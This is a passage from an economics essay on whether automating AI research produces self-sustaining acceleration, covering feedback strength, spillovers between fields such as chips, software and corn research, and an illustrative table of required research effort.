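With the highest of these estimates, the measured 9% would already be enough. It would be enough at any r above about 1.8, a value inside all four of the 90% ranges that Erdil and colleagues found for software. However, much more computing power has recently gone into coding agents. If research effort is now more than tripling each year and algorithms are improving no faster, r is lower than the table assumes.

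For corn, an error of this size in r would change how much labor is needed, but in AI research it could change whether progress speeds up or slows down when outside inputs stay fixed. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November 2026, above the earlier trend. A strengthening loop would produce faster gains like this, but so would more computing power or a few good ideas.

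Even a real acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half of the computation, reducing one's share to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. And some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so researchers who found better ones but had no additional chips might be unable to use them.

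How much other fields gain depends on which AI abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI systems might get very good at optimizing code, where a computer can quickly check the result, but improve much less at planning a crop trial. In that case, the supply of AI researcher-equivalents would grow very fast in AI research and a few similar fields but slowly in agriculture.

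### When fields help one another

Estimates made one field at a time omit the help each field gets from others. Crop scientists use faster computers, chip designers use better software, and AI researchers use both. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) develops a theory of growth in which fields form such a network. Cunningham and colleagues use its central result, that progress sustains its own acceleration if the combined strength of all the feedback loops in the network exceeds 1. This strength is the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities, which measure how strongly each field or input affects the growth of every other.

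With two fields, the result takes only a little algebra. Let c1 be the percentage by which research productivity in field 1 rises when field 2's output rises by one percent, and c2 the same in the other direction. If effort in both fields stays fixed, then

growth rate of g1 = c1·g2 − β1·g1

growth rate of g2 = c2·g1 − β2·g2

Progress in two fields can accelerate together only if c1·c2, the product of the spillovers between them, is greater than β1·β2. So both fields can accelerate even though research gets harder in each. Chips have a β of 0.2. If AI software had a β of 1, the product of the two βs would be 0.2, and spillovers of 0.5 in each direction would be enough. If chips were instead paired with corn, which has a β of 7.2, the spillovers would have to average about 1.2, which is hard to imagine. Joint acceleration is therefore most plausible among fields with a low β, which can also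 be the fields that supply AI labor to other fields.

Revenue can also create feedback loops, because better AI earns more money to spend on the chips and data that improve it further. In the version of the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive from this theory, the strengths of the research and economic loops add up. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Nobody has good estimates of how much they contribute, and they would work more slowly than the research loop because data centers take time to build.

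Spillovers also change the meaning of a field's β. Suppose corn research receives a modest spillover of 0.02, so that a doubling of chip density makes corn researchers about 1.4% more productive. Chip density has grown by 35% a year, which would have raised their productivity by 0.7% a year. The measured fall of 9.9% a year would then be the net result of a 10.6% fall from diminishing returns and a 0.7% gain from better computers.

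The table shows what this invented spillover would do to the effort corn needs after ten years, with λ at 1.

| Corn's pace | Chips' pace | Growth in effort needed per year | Required-effort factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 9.9% | 2.7 |
| Usual | Tenfold | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| Tenfold | Tenfold | 99% | 199,000 |
| Tenfold | Usual | 105% | 374,000 |

When every field speeds up by the same factor, the one-field estimate is right because the help from other fields speeds up too. If only corn speeds up, the estimate is too low, in this example by almost half. If computing advances much faster and corn only has to keep its usual pace, the estimate is too high, and 10,000 human researchers would need about 4,300 AI researcher-equivalents by year ten instead of 16,900.

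AI will probably speed up software and computing before it speeds up field trials, so the last case may be the most realistic one for agriculture over the next decade. Economists would need to measure the spillovers to know how much labor it saves. That is difficult with historical data because chip density has grown so smoothly that its effect on corn is hard to distinguish from that of any other steady trend.
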